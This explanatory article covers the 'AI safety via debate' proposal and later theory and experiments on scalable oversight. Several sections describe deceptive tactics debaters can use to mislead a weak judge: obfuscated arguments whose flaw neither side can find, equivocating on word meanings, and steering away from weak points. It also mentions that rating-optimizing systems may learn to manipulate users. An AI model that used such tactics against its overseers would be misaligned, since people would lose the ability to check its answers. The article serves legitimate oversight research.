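# "AI safety via debate" (2018): the proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei and the evidence since

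## What the 2018 paper proposed and the reasoning behind it

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns arguing about it. A human judge reads the argument and picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. They hoped that telling the truth would be the winning strategy, in which case a person could supervise systems much more capable than any person. Methods with that aim are now called scalable oversight.

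Developers mostly teach a model what people want by asking people. The model can imitate a person who can do the task. If people can't do the task but can recognize good work, the model can learn from their judgments instead. For example, few people could make a simulated robot do a backflip by controlling each joint, but anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. Human judgments fail as a training signal once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, because the model then earns the same reward for a right answer as for one that only looks right.

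*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) called such tasks "beyond human scale". Its examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Waiting for results is possible but slow; someone comparing two designs for a city's transit system would get a new data point only after ten years. The alternative is to reward something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system that optimizes strongly for high ratings may learn to manipulate users into giving them.

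Christiano's own research programme, prosaic alignment, looks for ways to align advanced AI in case it comes from scaling up known machine-learning methods, with no new insight into how intelligence works. These methods need a training signal, and nobody had one that expressed what humans wanted from work they could not evaluate, which was a pressing problem for the programme.

### The game

In its simplest form a debate runs as follows.

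1. Both debaters, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. Each debater's training pushes it to raise its own chance of winning, which can only come at the other's expense. The game is zero-sum.

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One network can play both sides and learn by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go, which also keeps the debaters about equally strong. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected a second model, trained to predict the judge's verdicts, to decide most of the training games. That model can be weaker than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

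After training, the model can answer a user's question without a debate, by giving its opening move as the answer. Running a debate at that stage is an optional way to gain extra confidence. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, conceded that debaters still use more computation than systems trained to answer directly, so less safe methods that need less computation might prevail.

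Debate can also be applied to answers much longer than a reply to a short question. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave the example of a 300-page book with one malicious argument buried in the middle. The judge does not have to read the book, because the opposing debater needs only to point out the bad passage. If opponents can reliably do that, the best opening move is to write a good book.

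Alice and Bob choose what to defend and may both defend the same thing, unlike barristers or school debaters, who must argue the side they are assigned. Irving and colleagues gave two reasons for not assigning sides. Rewarding one player for fooling the judge would require knowing beforehand what counts as fooling the judge, and it would deliberately train a system to deceive.

Irving and colleagues also departed from the rules of competitive debating, in which debaters lose marks for every point they leave unanswered. They proposed that a debater should win by demonstrating a flaw in just one of the opponent's points. This rule keeps debates short, but it works poorly for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, because an opponent could win by attacking any one of them. To address this, they suggested trying a system in which debaters attach a level of confidence to each point,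 so that a weak point is open to attack only if the debater making it has overstated it. They had no evidence that this works.

The proposal depends on what Irving, Christiano and Amodei call the central claim, that for a debater "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. The intuition is that a lie has to fit the facts around it. In the 2019 interview, Irving described a debate about whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to verify. A debater who misstates a definition loses as soon as the opponent points to Wikipedia. A debater who claims that quantum computers can do it must produce an algorithm, and the opponent can then question its details until the disagreement is about a piece of algebra, which the judge can check without understanding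 the rest.

If the central claim is true, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. They also hope that ordinary training methods would get close to that equilibrium, though nothing guarantees that training will be stable, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as ones trained without safety measures. If the claim is false, the game rewards persuasion whether or not the persuader is right.

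### One path through the tree

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice says Alaska. The judge would find this answer hard to assess on its own, because there might be a better place the judge has not thought of. Bob then says Bali. If the judge can compare any two destinations, two moves are enough to find the best one. If Alice names anything less than the best place, Bob can name a better one and win, so Alice can win only by starting with the best place.

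Comparisons can have hidden flaws, however. Bali is warmer, so Bob seems to have won, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one debater sees no way of changing the judge's mind again and resigns. The judge's own feeling of certainty is no reason to stop, since the judge would have felt certain after Bali and again, the other way, after the passport. (It is a toy example. A perfect player in Alice's position would have foreseen the expedited service and opened with something else.)

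This exchange leaves out many relevant points, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and that Hawaii is warm and needs no passport for an American. Alice would lose by switching from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. All the relevant points and counterpoints form a tree, with a branch for every possible reply. The reason for the right answer is the entire tree, which is too large for anyone to read. A debate follows one path from the root to a leaf. Irving and colleagues argue that this path is evidence about all the others because, at every fork, a debater chose the direction by looking for the weakest point in the other's case. If the weakest point holds, the stronger ones should hold as well. Spectators at a Go match similarly take a single game between two masters as evidence about which opening was better.

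The inference depends on the debaters' skill. In the interview, Irving gave the example of a debater who claims that there are no black swans when exactly one exists in the world. The correct reply is to point to it, but an opponent too weak to find it loses, and the judge is left with a false belief that the debate seems to support.

### What complexity theory adds

To make the argument about trees precise and work out how hard a question debate can settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H. It reads a question q, along with anything the debaters have said, and returns true or false. H has to be fast, meaning that its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question, for example as the square or cube of that length. The debaters have no such limit.

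With no debaters, the judge answers alone and can solve only problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. In machine learning, this setup corresponds to a model imitating a person.

If one system proposes an answer x for the judge H to check, the answer to the question q is yes when there is some x that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). Problems of this kind make up the class NP. A large sudoku is an example, since it may be very hard to solve but is easy to check. This setup corresponds to training a single model on human approval.

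Add an opponent. Alice offers x, Bob replies with y, and H decides. Alice can force a win if some x survives every possible reply: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for all". Each further turn adds another quantifier and moves one level up a ladder that complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. They believe that every level contains problems the one below it does not, though nobody has proved even that P and NP differ. If the number of turns may itself grow polynomially with the length of the question, the formula becomes

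∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

and the class becomes PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially, however long it takes. The theorem in the 2018 paper is that for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that perfect play, over polynomially many turns, gives the right answer.

The short proof uses a textbook result: for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast H and a polynomial number of turns for which the formula above is true exactly when the answer is yes. Alice chooses the x's after "there exists", and Bob chooses those after "for all". If the formula is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice does.

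The textbook result holds because the debaters can narrow a dispute over a long computation to a single step that H can check. A program with little memory may run for an exponential number of steps, far too many for H to follow, but a snapshot of its memory at any moment is short. Alice states what the memory contains at the end and at the halfway point. If the end state is wrong, one of the two halves must contain an error, and Bob says which. Alice then states the memory at the midpoint of that half, and they continue until only one step is in dispute. Debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, since a program could find the winner of any such game by trying every line of play and holding only one in memory at a time.

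The proposal built on mathematics from *Alternation* (1981), in which Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer described machines whose computations branch. At some points one successful branch is enough, and at others every branch has to succeed. They proved that such machines, given polynomial time, solve exactly the problems that ordinary machines solve in polynomial space, and they noted the connection with winning strategies in games. Irving and colleagues reinterpreted this model, with trained AI systems making the choices at the branches and a person doing the final check.

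Counting primes illustrates the procedure. There are six primes from 0 to 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the judge will catch the mistake if the two counts don't add up to seven. Since the true counts add up to six, at least one of Alice's is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits that half and gives two more counts, and Bob picks again.

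| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice has committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is three times five, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the false count in the other half at any stage, but it would have ended up on some other single number. If Alice had said six and counted honestly throughout, every half Bob could choose would have had a true count, and Bob would have lost.

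With 16 numbers, the judge could have counted without a debate. There are about 18 quintillion numbers of up to 64 bits, but the debate takes only 64 halvings. The judge still only has to add, subtract and test one number.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power and that the judge, who may be slow, never makes a mistake. To know which half holds the false count, Bob has to be able to count the primes in it, and real debaters will often be unable to do the equivalent. The verdict in the example depends on one check at the end, so a judge who believed that 15 is prime would have declared Alice right about all sixteen numbers. Human judges make mistakes and have prior beliefs. Irving and colleagues therefore called the result an analogy. It gives some reason to think that a weak judge need not limit what debate can supervise, but no reason to think that trained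 models will find the perfect play it assumes.

Under those idealised assumptions, the judge can do even less work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem and examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of the judge's own checking procedure, Bob points to one step as wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. If the procedure needs a circuit of about a million logic gates, reading 23 bits is enough.

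A complexity theorist might still ask why debate needs two debaters, since Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a fast verifier can establish the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted prover. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains why that result doesn't carry over. It applies to tasks with an exact mathematical definition, whereas human judgement is a black box, because we can ask a person a question and get an answer but have no code to inspect. Shamir's theorem no longer holds in general once a computation has to consult a black box. Competition between provers still allows a weak verifier to check a powerful one, and theorists had studied competing provers, without AI in mind, since at least the 1990s.

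### Amplification, the idea debate came from

Irving came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, an earlier proposal of Christiano's. In amplification, a person facing a question too hard to answer alone splits it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of a model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model then learns to give that answer directly. At first the model's replies are useless, so the person can answer only questions they could have answered alone. Once the model has learned those answers, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder questions. The model learns these too, and the cycle continues.

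Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiment did not test whether people can split up the questions they care about.

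In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving recalled how one proposal led to the other. He had imagined training a module to explain a model's answers, then another to explain the explanations, and so on, which he thought ridiculous. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo showed how far a system could get at a zero-sum game using search. If each module looked for flaws in the previous one's output, the endless stack of modules would become a two-player game.

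Debate corresponds closely to amplification, which Irving and colleagues divide into an answerer, a questioner who produces the subquestions, and a checker who assembles the final answer. The answerer matches a debater and the checker matches the judge. The questioner matches the opposing debater, because both decide which part of an answer to examine next. The two schemes also correspond to two definitions of PSPACE. Debate matches the definition based on adversarial games of polynomial length, and amplification matches the one based on recursion to polynomial depth, where a procedure keeps calling itself on smaller pieces of the problem.

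Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, used the vacation question to compare amplification with debate on the podcast AXRP in 2021. In amplification, one copy of a model looks up flight prices, another looks up climates and another looks up travel restrictions, and a new model learns to imitate the whole team. In debate, two models each represent that whole tree of considerations internally, but their arguments follow a single path through it, from a destination to the passport problem to the expedited service.

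Debate seemed to Irving and colleagues to have an advantage over amplification where good subquestions are hard to find. In standard amplification, the questioner learns from subquestions that people wrote, so a consideration that no person thinks of never enters the tree of questions. Irving's example was a group assessing a job applicant whose name sounds black. Nobody in the group means to discriminate, and nobody thinks to ask whether the name is affecting their judgement. A debater could raise that question, and the judge would only have to recognise a good point, which is easier than coming up with one.

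Debate also needs less depth than amplification. In amplification, people split a question into perhaps two to ten parts, while a debater can reply with any statement. If the judge can compare pairs, a debate can find the best of 1,000 destinations in two moves. Amplification would need about ten levels of halving. As in the black swan example, this advantage depends on strong debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei say it disappears if designers of an amplification scheme also train the questioner as an adversary.

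They called the equivalence approximate because the usual versions of debate and amplification differ in how the models learn. Debaters learn by reinforcement from one verdict on the whole game, while amplification gives feedback at every step and, in its simplest versions, trains the model by imitation. Designers can change both features in either scheme. Christiano and colleagues thought the largest conceptual difference was who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers them and has no stake in the original question. In debate, the player answering a subquestion has already committed to an answer to the original question, so it has a reason to slant its reply, and its opponent has a reason to look for the slant.

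## False arguments whose flaw cannot be found, and revised rules to handle them

Debate can expose a lie only if the other debater can find it. In late 2019, researchers at OpenAI began testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes their aim as finding rules that let a non-expert get correct answers from experts. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that they had countered several dishonest tactics but found one they could not stop.

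In each debate, one debater argued for the right answer to a physics question and the other for a wrong one. The judges had to be able to follow an argument without knowing enough physics to answer the questions on their own. Workers recruited online often paid too little attention, so the team accepted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

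In free discussion, a dishonest debater could avoid precise answers and steer away from the weak part of their argument. Barnes and Christiano responded by dividing the debate into rounds. In each round the debaters state their claims and object to each other's, and the next round covers only one of the disputed claims. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so changing the subject no longer helps.

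Another tactic was to shift the meaning of a word. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four. She says that three are between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5, and if he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each list is right on some reading of "between", but she has counted 5 twice.

The remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of its opponent from the time the opponent made a statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. Bob asks Alice's copy which range includes 5. If it names one range, Alice's count for the other is false, and if it gives inconsistent answers, Bob quotes them to the judge. Human debaters can't be copied, so for human debates the team proposed that a teammate who had seen the debate only up to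 that statement should answer instead.

### One false claim among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano could not stop one tactic, the obfuscated argument. An obfuscated argument supports a false conclusion, and neither debater can find the flaw in it, although both may know there is one. Barnes and Christiano use a small logic exercise to show how to build one.

Alice has to defend a false statement, F. She picks some statement A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

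- A
- A implies F

Together these claims would prove F. In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, the second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and neither debater knows which.

Alice now defends each claim in a similar way. To support A, she picks another 50% statement, B, and claims "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. The number of claims therefore doubles at every level, but only one claim at each level is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and Bob can be certain that F is false without knowing which of them is false. Checking one at random finds the false claim about 0.1% of the time.

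Physics arguments don't look like this, but the same tactic can be used in them. The dishonest debater picks a substantial claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues for that claim, and repeats the process. Eventually they are either defending something true or have accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they had been studying. They published worked examples, including problems about an iceberg and a ball on a string, but no figures for how often the tactic fooled judges. Their evidence shows that people can find and use the tactic, but not how often trained models would.

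Honest arguments can be as long and fragile as dishonest ones, so a judge can't rely on distrusting long arguments. Two honest physics arguments had each reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. A dishonest opponent can object that such an argument must contain a mistake they can't locate, and an honest opponent can say no more than that about an obfuscated argument. If the judge checks a step, it will be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the obfuscated one.

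The honest debater might answer that a skilled opponent would have found any mistake. Sometimes the judge can tell whether this is true. For example, Alice could argue that a huge number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. A quick test can show both debaters that the number isn't prime, but Bob would have to find a factor to say which range is wrong, and that can be too hard for him. A judge who knows that testing is easy and factoring is hard won't treat Bob's failure to name a range as evidence that Alice is right. In physics, the honest debater may have only an intuition, formed by seeing many similar problems, that a mistake would have shown up, and the judge can't check that intuition.

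### What debaters with limited computing power can prove

The 2018 theorem that debate could settle any problem in PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which nobody expected real debaters to have. The hope was that a model's compact understanding of a subject would let it find the weak point in an enormous argument, so that if the path it chose through the argument proved sound, the judge could accept the whole. With an obfuscated argument, the path can end at a sound claim just because the debater choosing it did not know where the flaw was.

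Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate between limited debaters can be trusted only for problems in a smaller class called MA. For these problems, someone can write out a complete argument of manageable length, and a fast checker can test it by choosing at random what to inspect. The checker must accept a good argument more than two thirds of the time and a bad one less than one third of the time. Debate is hardly needed when that much checking is possible, because both sides could write out their full arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on arguments too long or too fragile to check this way.

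Amplification has an equivalent weakness. A person can split a question into subquestions that the model can't reliably answer, and the resulting tree of answers may look as good as a sound one until somebody examines all of it.

### Writing out the whole argument

The first repair backed by a proof was doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023. Alice has to write out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

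*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post, gives the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The review must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. For every study, Alice has to predict whether a human expert would see such a flaw, and Bob can challenge any one of her predictions.

Obfuscation fails here because no step is hidden inside a larger claim, so Bob can check each one himself. If the task takes T steps, an honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however large T is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judges whose answers vary. Alice then predicts the probability that a person would say yes, and the judge samples several answers to test her prediction.

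The drawback is that the argument can become very long. A model may have learned a shortcut that answers a question in a few steps, while a justification that a person could check might be as long as the model's training data. Alice could save work by using shortcuts and expanding only the one that Bob challenges, but then she can again make claims that neither debater knows how to check.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores how Bob could expose such claims with test questions. In the factoring case, he could multiply two primes he has chosen and give the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If the copy says there is no factor in a range where Bob knows there is one, he has caught it bluffing. But for some problems, including some based on cryptographic functions, Bob can't produce test questions with known answers, and the idea did not become a general solution.

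### Making Alice show where Bob is wrong

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, keeps the shortcuts but changes who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim, and a person judges the final round.

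Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she does the same one level down, he is off by about a hundredth. Alice earns points in proportion to his error, so she earns almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

Bob can't defeat a true claim just by inventing low probabilities. In each round, Alice scores if his new estimates are inconsistent with his previous one and she correctly predicts the direction of the inconsistency. If Bob lies at the start, he must either contradict himself later or disagree with the human at the end. The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice gains more when she catches him than she lost before.

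This works only if Alice's argument is stable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines stability with a number, ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10. If exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail.

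A dishonest Bob can exploit this. When Alice makes a true ten-step argument, he can claim that one step is wrong and give each step a 10% chance of being the wrong one. Alice can challenge only one step, so she can show only that his estimate for that step was off by 10 percentage points. An honest Bob would give the same estimates for an obfuscated argument, so the protocol has to reject both arguments. It therefore needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. Without them, false arguments still lose on average, but some true ones lose too. Alice can't win with a true answer unless she knows a stable argument for it, even if both debaters know the answer is true. Mathematical proofs tend to be unstable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to proof-checking software and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

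The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The bound on Bob's work rises only moderately with Alice's work but exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so the splits have to be small. The two debaters must also have similar knowledge and ability. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the guarantee fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

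The main theorem was also wrong as first published. The 2025 version defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true given the ones before it, but the proof needed the chance that each subclaim is true by itself. These can differ greatly. If one of ten steps, chosen at random, is wrong, the tenth has a 90% chance of being right by itself, but it is certainly wrong if the first nine are right. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors of the corrected version of July 2026.

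Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the original version, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, on the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers disagreed about how reassuring it was. Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it should not be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on debate, asked why, since he thought most people who knew of the problem should find it significant that obfuscation threatened only the acceptance of true answers, not the rejection of false ones. Barnes answered that she had always understood the problem that way, and that the protocol did not solve the examples in her original post.

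The correction does not affect her objection, which seems right. A judge who rejected every argument that might be obfuscated would also be safe, but it is still unknown how many true answers have stable arguments. Barnes herself thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

### Picking one claim at random

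*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol by Brown-Cohen and the three researchers who corrected the theorem. It covers the same class of stable problems, but Bob no longer has to estimate any probabilities of truth. The protocol has these rules:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into subclaims and marks each one true or false. Everyone has agreed beforehand on a rule for combining the marks, such as a majority vote. If her marks don't produce her answer under that rule, she loses.
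3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the marks. If it is more sensitive than an agreed limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that he has calculated, and Alice has to defend her mark on it by returning to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of levels, a human judge answers the question that remains. Alice wins if her mark matches the judge's answer.

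Suppose an AI system has written a social science paper, and Alice is defending the paper's claim that a certain statistical assumption is justified. The agreed test is whether a majority of 99 published papers are sound and support the assumption. Alice says that 66 of them are and do. If the claim is false, this is true of at most 49, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and have at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false one.

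If the debate goes down three levels, with 99 subclaims and the same margin at each, Bob's chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64. If the judge makes no mistakes, an honest Alice never loses a run, so a single loss shows that Alice lied. About 293 independent runs are enough to catch a lie with 99% confidence, even though the full tree has 970,299 end points.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. If she is wrong about even one of the 50, she loses the majority, but Bob has only a 1/50 chance of picking that paper. Over three levels, his chance of finding the error could fall to 1 in 125,000. Under the rules, Alice loses at once for making such a delicate argument, even if all 50 papers do support the claim.

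For other combining rules, Bob gives each subclaim a weight and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. He makes the total weight as small as he can while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total is the sensitivity, ρ, which measures the same thing as stability. Complexity theorists call it fractional block sensitivity. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false marks must form a set that would overturn it, so their total weight is at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. In the example with 66 papers, each has a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4.

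In the prime-counting debate behind the 2018 theorem, Bob had to know which half contained the false count. Here he only needs to understand the argument's structure, so his guarantee holds however capable Alice is, and for each question rather than just on average.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, telling the truth is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that for every dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that beats it, which may depend on hers in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable, though their paper is purely theoretical.

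They also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If an argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge must consult human judgment on the order of ρᵈ times to find a flaw reliably, counting the times when Bob only predicts what a person would say. The new protocol matches that rate. The proof, like all the earlier theory of debate, treats a person as a black box that answers yes or no. Handling more sensitive arguments efficiently would therefore need some other kind of access to human judgment, or some known structure in it.

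The requirement remains even without Bob. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which tells the truth, and design protocols in which a verifier questions a single model. When the questions depend on human judgment, their method works if changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change the result. This stability lets the verifier check only a sample of the answers. Li and colleagues point out that this condition is a special case of low sensitivity.

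Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in a 2026 paper that a judge can decide a debate after reading only a few bits. They call the smallest number of bits the judge needs to read the debate query complexity, and prove that it grows only with the logarithm of the question's length for every problem debate can efficiently settle. For a question a million bits long, it is around 20. Their proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. They leave open whether the number stays so low for debaters who can't.

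## Experiments on whether debate helps a judge

The theorems don't settle whether a real judge gets more questions right after a debate. Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment on this in 2018, using images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, instead of words. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image, or four in a harder version, all from the digit's strokes.

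Two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing one pixel at a time, one claiming the true digit and the other a false one. Both planned by tree search, trying 10,000 continuations per move against the judge. At the end, the judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. The honest player got credit for an image only if it won nine separate games, one against each false digit.

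| Pixels | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar not committed to a digit | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

An uncommitted liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so the honest player has to rule out all nine with the same few pixels. Against a liar who has committed to "8", the honest player can use every pixel to rule out an 8. The judge was still easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9, probably because players could reveal only inked pixels. The honest player could not show the blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

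Players could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them, and they made no arguments in words, so the experiment provides little evidence about the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It does show that a judge can do well with very little evidence when two opponents choose that evidence. Irving and colleagues also built a game for people, in which two players describe a photo of a cat or a dog to a judge who can't see it, and each may reveal one pixel. They found lying extremely difficult in informal play, but published no figures.

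### Hiding the source from the judge

Debate is meant for AI systems that reason better than their judges. This was hard to test directly in 2018 because most AI systems were weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who had more information than the judge instead. Most of the early experiments with language did this by giving the debaters a text that the judge could not read, or could not read properly. The texts came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words.

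*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reported the first results, which were negative. Hired writers read each story and argued for a right or a wrong answer, with supporting quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story and this material. They did best when they saw the story and quotations without the arguments, and worst when they saw the story alone. A quarter of the workers surveyed afterwards said they mistrusted the arguments.

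The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the team added a round of counter-arguments, selected 16 good judges and gave them five minutes per decision. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports that judges were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

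These judges could still search the story themselves. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues gave judges no access to the story in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Skilled human debaters who had read it argued before these judges, who were right 84% of the time. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. That answer is wrong half the time. Judges were right 74% of the time with consultancy. It has since become the usual baseline because it resembles training a single model on human approval when people can't check its answers.

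In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. In the strongest version, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments for each turn and submitted the one rated most persuasive. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they answered without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which the 2018 proposal depends on because training by debate rewards persuasion.

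But a judge's accuracy is unusually easy to improve when the text is hidden. The judge hasn't read the text, so any genuine quotation helps, and the software verifies the quotations. A liar can quote selectively but can't invent a passage, much as a liar in the MNIST game can't invent a pixel.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because its judge hears only one side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debate with "double consultancy", where the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither side replies to the other. On easier questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with ordinary consultancy, 82.2% with double consultancy and 82.5% with debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. So most of debate's advantage came from the judge hearing both sides, and at most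 a few percentage points came from the sides answering each other.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, argued that debaters should ideally have an advantage over the judge in several abilities, not just access to hidden information. In addition to questions about a text hidden from the judge, they used mathematics, coding, logic and image problems, where the judge saw the whole question but was a weaker model than the debaters.

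Debate again beat consultancy. Compared with the judge answering alone, which is a more demanding baseline, debate clearly helped only when the judge could not see the text. Results on the other tasks were mixed, and accuracy sometimes fell, both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. Kenton and colleagues suggested that judging a debate may be an unusual task for models tuned to answer questions directly.

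Their main experiments also assigned the consultant a side, so it often had to defend an answer it would not have given. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead had a model, called the proposer, write a solution and defend it. In consultancy, the judge sees only the problem and the proposer's case. In debate, a second model, the critic, also says whether it agrees and argues for its view. Both models can win, unlike in the zero-sum game of 2018. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

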